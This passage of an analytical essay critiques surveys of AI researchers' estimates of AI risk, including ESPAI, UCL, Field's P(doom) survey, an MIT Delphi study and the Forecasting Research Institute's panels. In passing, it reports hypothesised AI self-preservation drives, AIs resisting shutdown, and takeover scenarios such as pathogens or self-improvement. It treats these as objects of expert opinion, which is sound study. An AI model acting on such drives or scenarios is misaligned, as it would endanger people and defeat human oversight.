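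All of these forecasts date from October 2023, and some of the predicted dates already look too late. The researchers expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could solve a long-standing problem in mathematics. Their combined forecast gave AI less than a 50 percent chance of solving such a problem within ten years, but AI systems solved several in 2026. When respondents named a job that would be among the last to be automated, the most common category was computer and mathematical work. Anyone who gave late dates for HLMI because mathematics seemed hard would presumably give earlier ones now, and their estimates of total risk might rise as a result.

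### Optimists who see a serious risk

In the same survey, 68 percent of respondents thought good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones. Of these net optimists, 48 percent still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance, so about a third of all respondents were optimists who saw a risk of that size. In total, 58 percent of respondents saw such a risk, so net optimists made up more than half of that group.

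Someone can consistently be optimistic about AI and still see a serious risk. A respondent who gives 65 percent to the two good outcomes, 15 percent to a neutral one, 12 percent to a bad one and 8 percent to an extremely bad one is clearly an optimist, but most people would refuse to board a plane with an 8 percent chance of crashing. Pessimists can be equally mixed. Of the net pessimists, 59 percent gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5 percent chance.

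A survey that asks only about optimism will therefore overstate the number of people who think the risk is low. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 survey by The Generation Lab in which 72 percent of 216 computer science professors were somewhat or extremely optimistic about where "we will land with AI in the end". This result doesn't show how many of them would put the chance of extinction at 0.1 percent and how many at 10 percent.

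Experts can also dismiss other people's worries and still see a substantial risk themselves. Grace's team asked a random subset of 671 respondents how far concerns about future AI risks are due to misunderstandings of AI research, and 55 percent answered "almost entirely" or "to a large extent". That figure should roughly hold for all respondents, 58 percent of whom gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance. At least one in eight must therefore have held both views. Perhaps they thought the public was worried about the wrong things.

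Views about the speed of AI development are just as hard to interpret. In 2023, 35 percent of respondents said they would be most optimistic about humanity's future if progress over the next five years were slower than the current rate, and 39 percent said if it were faster. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) describes a newer survey of AI researchers in which more than half favored slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. The questions differ, so these figures don't measure a change of opinion. And a harm critic worried about jobs could want a slowdown as much as someone who expects extinction.

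### The people who didn't answer

Grace's team invited Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), to take its survey in 2023, but he declined after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He objected to having to assume HLMI, which not every AI researcher takes for granted, and he thought almost any answer to such questions could support an alarming conclusion.

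He has a point about how people use the results. Five percent on the HLMI question means 5 percent if HLMI exists, and a report that omits the "if" overstates the risk estimate of everyone who doubts that HLMI is coming. But the three extinction questions don't assume that HLMI exists, and their medians were also 5 or 10 percent. A survey also needs a question like the one he dislikes to distinguish Ingrid from Omar. It would be fairer to criticize the question order, because everybody answered the HLMI question before reaching an extinction question, and some of them may still have been imagining that HLMI exists.

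Dietterich also doubted that most respondents perform a careful risk analysis, and noted that they don't have to back up their predictions. Both points seem right. He would rather fund research that carefully assesses each risk and benefit. That would take much longer, and someone would still have to judge the parts that research can't settle.

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He told Scientific American that it emphasizes "baseless speculation" about extinction without specifying how it would happen, and that such vague notions serve as a smokescreen for more urgent problems. He seems to hold the harm critique and to sympathize somewhat with the refusal to quantify. But the totals include his answers, and nobody can distinguish them from those of a respondent who found the questions sensible.

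Margaret Mitchell (not Melanie Mitchell), chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored an invitation to take the survey, as she generally does when strangers email her asking for more work. She suspected that the people who answer are more junior or keen to be heard. She also noticed that Grace's team hadn't included the leading conferences on AI and ethics, such as FAccT, which covers fairness, accountability and transparency.

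Grace replied to such criticisms in AI Impacts' FAQ of October 2025. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so most people wouldn't have known that extinction would come up. It did name some of the team and link to earlier rounds, but different names and logos made no systematic difference to the response rate in 2022. About 15 percent of the people who opened the survey left without answering anything, and 95 percent of those who answered at least one question reached the end. Grace calculates that the medians would still be 5 percent even if everyone who dropped out or skipped an extinction question had been among the least worried.

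Her best evidence concerns people who had barely considered the topic. The team asked how much thought respondents had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. The examples for the two lowest options were "I can't remember thinking about this" and that it had come up in conversation a few times. People who chose either option gave human extinction or disempowerment a median probability of 5 percent, the same as the whole sample. They are very unlikely to have taken the survey to raise the alarm about AI.

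This reply refutes the accusation that worried activists produced the 5 percent figure. But it also means that people with hardly any opinion gave the same median as everyone else, which makes the figure look more like a common first impression than the product of expertise. Respondents who had thought about the topic a lot gave a median of 9 percent on the extinction questions. They may have learned something, or they may have thought about it because they were already worried. The paper's tables also conflict on the "extremely bad" outcome of HLMI. One shows 71 percent of these respondents giving it more than a 10 percent chance, which would put their median above 10 percent, but another puts the median of people who had thought more at 5 percent.

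Mitchell was correct that senior researchers respond less. Those with at least 1,000 citations were 69 percent as likely to take part as the average person invited. Their lower response rate made little difference to the result, because 59 percent of them gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance, compared with 58 percent of all respondents. Among people with 20 or more years in their field, only 48 percent did, which puts that group's median slightly below 5 percent.

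Grace concedes that some people stay away because of their opinions, as Dietterich did. A tiny informal poll suggested that they might be around 10 percent of the non-respondents, although she thinks this unlikely. At that rate, they would make up about 8.5 percent of the people the team reached. If all of them would have put the probability of extremely bad outcomes below 5 percent, and the other non-respondents think like the respondents, the share who answer at least 5 percent would fall from 58 to 53 percent and the median would not change. Grace's conclusion would still hold, but not by a huge margin, since the median would drop below 5 percent if more than about 16 percent of the non-respondents were skeptics of this kind.

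Her replies don't address the missing ethics conferences. They show that the respondents resemble the people the team invited, but Mitchell's complaint is partly about who was invited. Researchers at FAccT may be especially likely to hold the harm critique. Harm critics may also avoid the survey when they are invited, though the evidence is very weak. In 2024 the team added a link that let people explain why they weren't taking part. Only 12 people used it, and two of them gave the harm critique as a reason. They mentioned wanting to prevent consequences they expected from such research, including attention going to long-term risks at the expense of "systemic problems".

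Grace also admits it is unclear which disasters respondents have in mind. Some wrote in risks other than extinction, so part of the 5 percent may reflect outcomes like a permanent dictatorship. She is less worried that respondents write 5 percent when they mean one in a million, since they would more naturally enter 0 or 1.

### A question about scaling alone

In a 2025 survey with 475 respondents, the AAAI included a question about method, asking whether scaling up current AI approaches would lead to AGI. Seventy-six percent doubted that it would.

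This question isolates a belief that ESPAI mixes with several others. Someone who gives a late date for HLMI might distrust language models, expect a war, or think intelligence needs a living body. The AAAI's respondents only had to judge whether scaling up current approaches would be enough. Their answers are also easier to test than a 5 percent chance of extinction. If larger versions of the 2025 systems matched people at most cognitive work, the 76 percent would have been wrong, and it would be clear which belief was mistaken. They could still reply that the successful systems relied on methods introduced after 2025, which would not count as "current approaches".

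Counting the 76 percent as holding the slow-progress view would be a mistake, because doubting a method doesn't imply a date. Marcus, Jaeger and a concerned researcher who expects a better method within three years would all give the same answer. The 2023 ESPAI respondents, who had also published at leading AI venues, gave HLMI a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2047, so doubts about scaling could well coexist with fairly early dates. To find out, the AAAI would have had to ask the doubters how long they expected the alternative to take.

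The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, had to guess at this belief because it instead asked 350 experts how many actors would be able to develop frontier AI in 2035. Forty-six percent expected a few, 54 percent expected dozens of states and other groups, and hardly anyone chose an answer in between. CFR thinks the split is probably between experts who expect better AI to keep requiring more data and computing power, which only a few actors can afford, and experts who expect a breakthrough that makes frontier AI cheap to develop. This explanation is plausible, but the experts could also have disagreed about export controls, theft or how freely companies will share their models. Adding the AAAI's question to the survey would have shown whether the two groups disagreed about scaling.

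## Surveys of what AI researchers believe and fear

Grace's team learned how likely thousands of researchers think a catastrophe is, but much less about what each of them fears most. O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) asked AI researchers "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and let them answer in their own words. The survey ran from June 20 to July 22, 2024. The team analyzed 4,260 responses, 3,718 of which included an answer to this question.

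### One worry each

The researchers sorted the answers by hand into 51 categories and could put a single answer in up to three of them. These are some of the results:

| Greatest worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Public misunderstanding of AI | 5.4% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
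| Nothing | 1.4% |

The team presents the figure for existential risk, about 3 percent, as a corrective to the attention that extinction gets. That figure is the share of people who named existential risk as their greatest worry, whereas ESPAI's median of 5 percent is a probability of extinction, so the two are compatible. Suppose a researcher thinks AI has a 95 percent chance of putting millions of people out of work and a 5 percent chance of causing human extinction. She could easily name jobs as her greatest worry, because she expects the layoffs to happen. If every AI researcher thought as she does, the median probability of extinction would be 5 percent and nobody would name existential risk. Conversely, somebody who gives extinction a 0.5 percent chance might still name it, because nothing else would be as bad.

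A probability question measures how likely people think an event is, and their answers shouldn't depend on how severe or how soon it would be. The UCL question records only one worry per person, which they may have chosen by weighing likelihood, severity and timing in their own way, or because it came to mind first. They may have many others. When respondents could select harms from a list elsewhere in the survey, 77 percent selected misinformation and fake news (Tech Brew, 2025), but only 8.8 percent named misinformation as their one worry. Similarly, 65 percent selected the use of personal data without consent, but 4 percent named privacy as their one worry.

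The 3.4 percent also leaves out some people who fear powerful AI. The team had separate categories for alignment and control, advanced AI (2.0 percent), unspecified fears about safety (1.6 percent) and human disempowerment (1.0 percent). Depending on how much these overlap with each other and with existential risk, the five categories cover between 4 and 12 percent of the answers. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, agrees in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3 percent figure is incomplete. Karanam also found that few people who worried about misuse described a specific case, so it is unclear how many were thinking of an engineered epidemic and how many of a student cheating on an essay.

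Skeptics are even harder to find in these categories. Since hardly anyone said that nothing worried them, people who would put the probability of extinction near zero are presumably spread across all the other worries. A complaint about hype fits the harm critique, the slow-progress view and the biological-requirement view equally well. The regulation category (4.0 percent) combines people who fear too little regulation with people who fear too much. One respondent worried about armed forces and profit-hungry corporations using much "stupider" AI for their own benefit, and not about a superintelligent AI going rogue. The team counted this answer under malicious use, although it combines doubt about AI takeover with a harm critic's concern.

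The survey also asked whether AGI is inevitable. Fifty-one percent of respondents agreed, 24 percent disagreed and the rest did neither. Among those who agreed, 5 percent worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1 percent of those who disagreed. Hype was the main worry for 2 percent of those who agreed and 10 percent of those who disagreed. Doubt about the technology probably does lead some people to dismiss the danger, but it can't be the main reason that so few respondents named existential risk, because about 95 percent of those who consider AGI inevitable also named some other worry.

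The AGI question included no definition or date. Someone with the slow-progress view could agree that AGI is inevitable, while someone who expects governments to ban it would have to disagree.

### The dispute between the two survey teams

O'Donovan and colleagues object to probability questions on principle. They argue that ESPAI treated researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future. In their view, asking researchers for a probability of extinction reveals very little about how diverse or uncertain their opinions are, and prevents them from describing the problem in other terms. They also point out that the organization behind ESPAI focuses on existential risk. They take from the sociology of technology the idea that the people closest to a technology tend to be less certain about it than people one step removed.

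The complaint about framing is fair, especially for harm critics, whose main concern can't be expressed as a probability of extinction. ESPAI did, however, include a question about how much concern other scenarios deserve. The complaint about diversity is weaker, because ESPAI respondents disagreed widely about the probability of extinction. UCL's own results reveal little about uncertainty, because a hundred researchers who were each certain of a different danger would also produce a long list of worries, none of them dominant.

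The team goes beyond its data when it concludes that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" rather than as potential superintelligence. About half of the respondents also agreed that AGI is inevitable. They may expect very powerful AI and still worry more about who will use it.

Grace's objections, in AI Impacts' FAQ, are about sampling. She notes that UCL's response rate was only 4 percent and that she found no report of efforts to measure whether nonrespondents had different views. She also criticizes the lack of transparency about whom the team chose to invite and notes that it apparently excluded 20 percent of the completed surveys.

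UCL's paper of March 2026 answers some of this. The team collected the names of 165,226 authors who had posted AI papers on a preprint site since 2020 and invited a random 99,516 of them. It kept only completed surveys from people who had ticked "yes" on the consent form. The paper's response rate of 7.6 percent counts all 7,595 people who started the survey. The 4,260 responses analyzed are 4.3 percent of the invitations, so Grace's figure is better for comparison.

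A low response rate distorts the result only if people with certain worries were less likely to answer. For existential risk to be the greatest worry of 10 percent of AI researchers, those researchers would have to have been only about a third as likely as the others to respond. That is possible, since the survey came from a center for responsible innovation and offered no payment, so it may have appealed most to people interested in AI's social effects. But that would be a big difference, and Grace herself says that AI researchers commonly seem more concerned about issues other than extinction. Her objections are a good reason to distrust the exact percentages, but they don't make it likely that most researchers worry about extinction above all.

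### Letting software find the groups

Another approach is to ask everyone the same questions and look for people with similar patterns of answers. Bao (2022), in *Scientists' Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed researchers at US institutions who had written AI papers. The survey ran in March and April 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. Of the 29,655 people who received an invitation, 2,352 (8 percent) responded. They rated how likely AI is to have various effects, from "not at all likely" to "certain". Bao, Krause and colleagues had already studied the US public's views of AI's risks and benefits in the same way in *Whose AI?*.

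The analysis included eight of the effects. The four benefits were a stronger US economy, better national security, better health and help against terrorism. The four risks, which did not include extinction, were greater inequality, too much power for some people, threats to personal liberty and the loss of jobs to automation.

In 2025, Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard published a latent profile analysis of AI scientists' answers. This method assumes that a population contains a few hidden groups whose members tend to answer alike. The analyst picks a number of groups, and the software searches for the group sizes and average answers that would make the actual data most probable. The analyst repeats this with more groups and compares the results, usually with a score that rewards a close fit and penalizes extra groups. The software doesn't interpret the groups, so the analyst has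 to name them.

The software also calculates how likely each person is to belong to each group. As a simplified example, suppose that 40 percent of scientists see high risks and high benefits ("ambivalent") and 20 percent see high risks and low benefits ("skeptical"). Suppose also that 90 percent of the ambivalent scientists and 30 percent of the skeptical ones think AI will probably improve health. If a scientist from one of these two groups agrees, the probability that she is ambivalent is (0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3), or about 86 percent. Her other answers raise or lower this figure in the same way.

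O'Donovan and colleagues report the results of the 2025 article. The table compares them with those in Bao's dissertation, which grouped the scientists using a related method called latent class analysis.

| Group | Risks | Benefits | Scientists (2025 article) | Public (2025 article) | Scientists (2022 dissertation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent | High | High | 40.9% | 21.2% | 41% |
| Ambiguous | Medium | Medium | 28.8% | 45.9% | 9% |
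| Positive | Low | High | 20.6% | 4.4% | 23% |
| Skeptical | High | Low | 9.5% | 25.3% | 21% |
| Indifferent | Low | Low | 0.2% | 3.1% | 6% |

"Skeptical" here means doubtful about AI's benefits and worried about its risks, which is nearly the opposite of what journalists mean by an AI risk skeptic. Bao describes an older scheme that calls this combination "negative", which would have been less confusing. In the dissertation, the skeptical group resembled harm critics. It was the least willing to put fast progress ahead of protecting society from unknown risks, and the most worried that AI would worsen discrimination by race, income, health and every other trait listed. Someone who expects great things from AI and dismisses talk of extinction would probably be in the positive group. The headline "Only 9.5 percent of AI scientists are skeptics" would therefore mislead almost all readers.

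The size of the skeptical group is also uncertain. It was 21 percent in the dissertation and less than half that in the article, while the ambiguous group roughly tripled. Many people whom the dissertation counted as skeptical probably saw moderate benefits, so a different method could easily put them in another group. The ambivalent group barely changed, so its size is the more reliable finding. About two in five of these scientists combined hope with fear, as did the ESPAI optimists who saw a serious risk.

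These groups can't distinguish Ingrid from Omar, who could both give the same ratings for jobs, health and inequality.

### Nine statements and two clusters

Severin Field's survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, posted in January 2025, deals much more directly with why people doubt the risk. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and 111 (about 10 percent) responded. The survey defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

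Respondents rated nine statements on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The statements came from 2022 interviews in which another researcher, Vael Gates, presented AI experts with standard arguments for existential risk. Field transcribed 42 interviews, had the language model Claude extract the main objections and counterarguments, and reworded the top nine as statements. An advantage of this procedure is that experts really make these objections. But people who have just heard an argument about extinction will mostly respond to that argument, so the interviews may have produced fewer complaints about the attention given to extinction or about the use of probabilities.

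| Statement (shortened) | Agreed | What agreement suggests |
|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | Slow-progress view, or other priorities |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | Almost any kind of doubt |
| We can always just turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | Overstated-risk view |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | Overstated-risk or biological-requirement view |
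| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | Concern |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | Concern |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | Capable AI may come fairly soon |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | Low priority for safety |
| Some AIs may have welfare that matters morally | 57% | Nothing about catastrophe |

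Field then looked at which statements went together. People who thought the risks were overstated also tended to think that AIs will be tools without goals and that people can turn them off. Field calls this perspective "AI as a controllable tool". People who expected AIs to have self-preservation drives also tended to want researchers to be concerned, a perspective Field calls "AI as an uncontrollable agent". Field concludes that AI experts hold two distinct worldviews.

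The correlations can't establish that. A correlation measures how closely the answers to two statements go together, on a scale from −1 to 1, and says nothing about how many kinds of people gave them. Four positions can easily produce two clusters of statements. Suppose the mixed panel of 100 rates three of Field's statements by simply agreeing or disagreeing:

| Position | People | Risks are overstated | We can turn AIs off | Researchers should be concerned |
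|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological-requirement view | 15 | Agree | Agree | Disagree |
| Slow-progress view | 30 | Agree | Disagree | Disagree |
| Overstated-risk view | 30 | Agree | Agree | Disagree |
| Concerned | 25 | Disagree | Disagree | Agree |

"Overstated" and "turn off" then have a correlation of 0.52, while "researchers should be concerned" has a correlation of −0.52 with "turn off" and −1 with "overstated". Field's diagram of the clusters shows correlations of 0.25 or more, so the panel would seem to contain a tool camp and an agent camp. The biological-requirement and overstated-risk groups would give identical answers to all three statements, although one puts the chance of capable AI at 1 percent and the other at 90 percent.

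The same pattern could appear if there were no camps and people ranged from very relaxed to very worried, with most in between. A correlation of 0.25 is modest, meaning that answers to one statement account for about 6 percent of the variation in answers to the other. Many respondents also don't fit either camp. Since 43 percent thought the risks were overstated and 77 percent wanted researchers to be concerned, at least 20 percent agreed with both.

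Counting the positions would require grouping people, as Bao did, instead of statements, and 111 respondents is a small sample for that. No method can find a position that the statements don't cover. None of Field's nine statements covers whether computers could ever reach AGI, whether talk of extinction distracts from present harm, or whether anyone can estimate the risk. Some respondents raised such points in free-text answers. One doubted that it is "ever possible for neural techniques" to produce AGI, and another thought the most pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways".

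### Are "too far away" and "overstated" the same people?

Nearly equal shares of respondents agreed with "too far away" (42 percent) and "overstated" (43 percent), but these figures don't show whether the same people agreed with both. The overlap could be anywhere from zero to 42 percent of respondents. If the two beliefs were independent, it would be about 18 percent.

Field writes that "too far away" correlates highly with other beliefs, but leaves it out of the cluster diagram and doesn't count the people who agreed with both that statement and "overstated". Even if the two were highly correlated, many respondents could have agreed with only one. At a correlation of 0.5, about 30 percent of respondents would hold both beliefs and a quarter would hold exactly one (12 percent only "too far away" and 13 percent only "overstated").

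The averages by profession hint that these beliefs are distinct. On the five-point scale, where 3 is neutral, industry respondents averaged 3.57 for "overstated" but only 2.93 for "too far away". Some of them must therefore have been more confident that the risks are overstated than that AGI is far off, as one would expect of people like Omar. But there were fewer than 20 industry respondents, so this is weak evidence.

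The wording would be a problem even with a bigger sample. "Too far away to be worth worrying about" combines a date with a judgment about priorities, so someone who expects AGI in 60 years but wants to start preparing now has to disagree. "Generally overstated" depends on whose statements the respondent has in mind. Someone who puts the risk at 5 percent could reasonably agree after hearing a 99 percent estimate.

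The 42 percent figure also predates AI's mathematical results of 2026. Field defined AGI by its ability to do research, so the share would probably be lower now.

### Why the least concerned knew fewer safety concepts

Field also asked how well respondents knew four terms from AI safety. One was "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with almost any goal will tend to seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on. Sixty-three percent had never heard of it or had only heard the name. The abstract reports that only 21 percent had heard of it, but 21 percent is the share who knew it at least fairly well. Another term was "scalable oversight", which refers to ways of supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people. Among respondents who knew this term, 15 percent thought we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41 percent of the others.

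Field suggests that skepticism may come more from not knowing the safety literature than from disagreeing with it. If so, survey organizers could discount many low estimates of risk as uninformed, which makes it important to check the other explanations.

People may skip a literature because they already find its subject implausible, but the link may also come from profession. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the fellowship at which Field did the study. They know these terms because of their job, and most were presumably worried before they took it. There were apparently only seven of them, since all their averages are whole numbers of sevenths. They averaged 1.57 for "overstated", while everyone else averaged around 3.3. If their knowledge of instrumental convergence was also 1.5 standard deviations above everyone else's, they alone would produce a correlation of about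 −0.17 between knowing the term and thinking the risks overstated, compared with the −0.23 Field found. Most of the link could therefore come from these few researchers, and recalculating the correlation without them would show whether it does.

People can also know an idea without knowing the term for it. Fifty-one percent of respondents expected advanced AIs to develop self-preservation drives, a large part of what "instrumental convergence" means, although most of them barely knew the term. A skeptic could also reverse the argument from ignorance and claim that fear of AI comes from not knowing how it works, because the most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with ordinary machine-learning concepts.

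An experiment within the survey tested more directly whether reading changes minds. Respondents rated the statements before and after reading one of four short texts, which Field assigned at random. Three were warnings about technology, by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention AGI or existential risk. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. This counts a little against the idea that skeptics only need to hear the arguments. However, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect, because only 87 people completed this stage, about 22 per text, and a few minutes of reading is not enough to learn a field.

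Several of these explanations may be true at once. For now, a low estimate from someone who has never heard of instrumental convergence does not prove that they would answer differently after learning about it.

### Rating one kind of harm at a time

Harm critics had little opportunity in any of these surveys to say how likely they think each danger is. They could do so in the Delphi study *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, led by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland. The study surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 and appeared in June 2026. The organizers sorted the dangers of AI into 24 risks, from discrimination and loss of privacy to weapons and AI systems that pursue unintended goals. For each risk within their expertise, the experts assigned probabilities, totaling 100 percent, to five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic.

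They did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and organizations add no new AI-specific safeguards. In the other scenario, they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. The table gives the average probability of catastrophic harm for some of the risks:

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
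| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralization of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | About 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

Environmental harm (12 percent) and inequality and unemployment (11 percent) also stayed above 10 percent with pragmatic safeguards. An expert who put inequality at 30 percent and misalignment at 1 percent would count here as an ally of the harm critics. The second scenario also gives some information about how much experts trust safeguards, since someone whose estimate for misalignment dropped from 20 to 1 percent evidently thinks that practical measures would work. But the organizers deliberately described these measures only briefly, so the experts may have imagined very different ones.

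The percentages are not comparable with ESPAI's, because "catastrophic" has a far lower threshold here. An outcome qualifies if it causes more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or damage to society on a similar scale. MIT's summary of the study, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, lists ten areas of harm that the experts had to consider, including privacy, democratic norms and the environment. This breadth lets harm critics express their concerns, but it also means that two experts who both answered 18 percent for the centralization of power may have had different disasters in mind, such as a costly monopoly and a permanent dictatorship. The organizers acknowledge that such outcomes may not be equally bad.

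All the experts also chose the three risks that most concerned them from the full list. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 26.8 percent, followed by the centralization of power, with 23.5 percent. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth by concern but only twentieth by expected severity. As with the UCL question, the harms that worry people most may not be the ones they give the highest estimates.

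The study is hard to use for identifying harm critics, mainly because the experts estimated only the risks they knew well. A specialist in discrimination might not have estimated the risk of misalignment, so the averages for those two risks may come from largely different people. A panel could fix this by having everyone rate a few risks of both kinds. It would still need to ask the model questionnaire's question about whether talk of extinction makes the other harms harder to address.

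## Forecasting panels that ask under stated assumptions

In the Delphi study, experts imagined one world with new safeguards and one without. The Forecasting Research Institute instead asks how likely a catastrophe is if AI improves slowly, and again if it improves rapidly. This should separate people who doubt that capable AI is coming from people who doubt that it would be dangerous. The institute also rewards accuracy and collects written reasons. In the XPT, its first large panel, it asked such questions only in a post-tournament survey, but the answers still reveal a lot about the skeptics who took part.

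### Why superforecasters saw less risk

The XPT ran from June to October 2022. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 any time soon, so on the long-run questions the Forecasting Research Institute rewarded people for predicting the other participants' forecasts. It defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. A post by Rose Hadshar and the institute gives the median forecasts for a catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 as 12 percent for the AI experts and 2.13 percent for the superforecasters. For extinction, the experts' median was about eight times the superforecasters'. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion moved neither side much. In 2023, smaller groups of skeptics and concerned participants looked for the reasons, as the institute's *Results from an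 Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes.

The teams' written summaries center on two disputes: whether advanced AI would arrive in time (*a*) and whether it could kill nearly everyone (*c*). On the first, skeptics argued that scaling laws, the pattern by which larger models trained on more data perform better, might stop holding. On the second, they argued that millions of people live in remote places, that an AI would gain little by hunting them down, and that people would defend themselves. Others replied that an AI could use engineered pathogens or nuclear weapons, or improve itself until it found something worse, and that it might only need to succeed once.

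The dispute about danger seems to have mattered much more than the dispute about timing. Participants estimated the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2100. The superforecasters' median was about 75 percent and the AI experts' was 87 percent. That difference could explain a factor of about 1.2 in their risk estimates, but not the eightfold gap between them. Timing may explain somewhat more than this, because the medians for 2050 were further apart, at 20.5 and 46 percent, and an AGI that arrives earlier has longer to do damage before 2100. These figures come from only about 30 superforecasters and five AI experts.

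The survey after the tournament tested this more directly by telling participants to assume that AGI had arisen by 2070. It defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labor, or AI that would transform the world just as much.

| Median probability of extinction | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2100, from AI, with no assumption | 0.225% | 2% |
| By 2100, assuming AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
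| By 2200, assuming AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

Under the assumption, the gap for 2100 shrank only from ninefold to sixfold. Most of it should have disappeared if the superforecasters had merely expected slow progress. The typical superforecaster therefore resembled Omar, who trusts the safeguards, more than Ingrid, who doubts that capable AI is coming.

Hadshar concludes that superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimates when they assumed AGI, but the true effect may be smaller. The question in the later survey was about human extinction and didn't specify that AI had to cause it. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 from any cause was already 1 percent in the tournament, so someone who read the question literally could have answered 1 percent while thinking that AGI adds no danger. This possibility makes it even more likely that the superforecasters held the overstated-risk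 view, since if they read the question literally, their estimate for extinction caused by AI would be below 1 percent.

With the deadline moved to 2200, the experts' median is only a little more than twice the superforecasters'. Some superforecasters may think AGI is dangerous but would take a long time to destroy humanity. Other dangers during the extra century could also explain part of the change.

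When the institute asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among existential risks, both groups gave AI the largest share, even though the superforecasters had given low estimates of its risk.

The size of the gap between experts and superforecasters also depends on who took part. Commenters on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* noted that 42 percent of the experts, but only 9 percent of the superforecasters, had attended an effective altruism meetup. Worry about AI is common in effective altruism, a philanthropic movement. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. A different set of experts might have been much closer to the superforecasters.

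### What the 2025 accuracy check can settle

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* shows that both the AI experts and the superforecasters had underestimated AI. In July 2025, AI systems performed at gold-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad, which the experts had considered 8.6 percent likely and the superforecasters 2.3 percent. AI also did better than expected on three standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. On average, the experts had given these four results a probability of 24.6 percent, and the superforecasters 9.7 percent.

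The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. The superforecasters were too optimistic about green hydrogen and carbon capture, but the experts' forecasts for these were worse.

The superforecasters' low risk estimates don't depend mainly on slow AI progress, so their large errors about progress don't by themselves make those estimates less trustworthy. Suppose one person held all the superforecasters' median views, with a 75 percent chance of AGI by 2100 and a 0.38 percent chance of extinction from AI. If she became certain of AGI by 2100 and changed nothing else, her risk estimate would rise only to about 0.5 percent, a sixth of the experts' 3 percent. Her forecasts of test scores were not evidence about whether people can control AI. The institute also found no correlation between accuracy on the 38 questions and participants' estimates of long-term risk.

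Test scores may be a poor guide even to when human-level AI will arrive. Epoch AI analyzed a survey in which 421 people, most of them worried about AI, forecast its progress during 2025. Those who expected HLMI (machines that beat human workers at every task) by 2030 predicted test scores about as well as those who expected it later. Some people expect rapid gains on tests but think the tests measure little of what HLMI requires, so high scores alone would give them little reason to expect it sooner. Epoch AI gives the example of Ege Erdil, a cofounder of Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is decades away.

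### How LEAP collects forecasts and reasons

LEAP began in June 2025, and the institute plans to survey the same people monthly for at least three years. The panel's founding paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, reports 339 experts, of whom 119 work in AI policy, 76 in computer science, 76 in the AI industry and 68 in economics. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Experts receive $2,000 a year, and there are prizes for accurate forecasts and good written explanations. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, about three times as long as respondents spent on Grace's survey.

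People with ties to effective altruism made up 28 percent of respondents but only 14 percent of the people the institute invited. Giving them less weight to correct for this barely changed the results.

For a question about a quantity, such as AI's future score on a test, each expert usually gives 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. The institute fits a curve to these three numbers, which lets it separate each expert's uncertainty from the disagreement between experts. Suppose one expert expects a score of 50 and another expects 70, each with a standard deviation of 10 points. The variance (the standard deviation squared) within each forecast is 100. The two forecasts are each 10 points from their average of 60, so the variance between them is also 100, half of the total of 200.

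In the real panel, uncertainty within each expert's forecast made up 49 percent of the variation across all such questions in the first three waves, and disagreement between experts made up the other 51 percent. Experts whose middle forecast is low therefore often consider fast progress quite possible, so a low middle forecast alone doesn't make someone a convinced skeptic.

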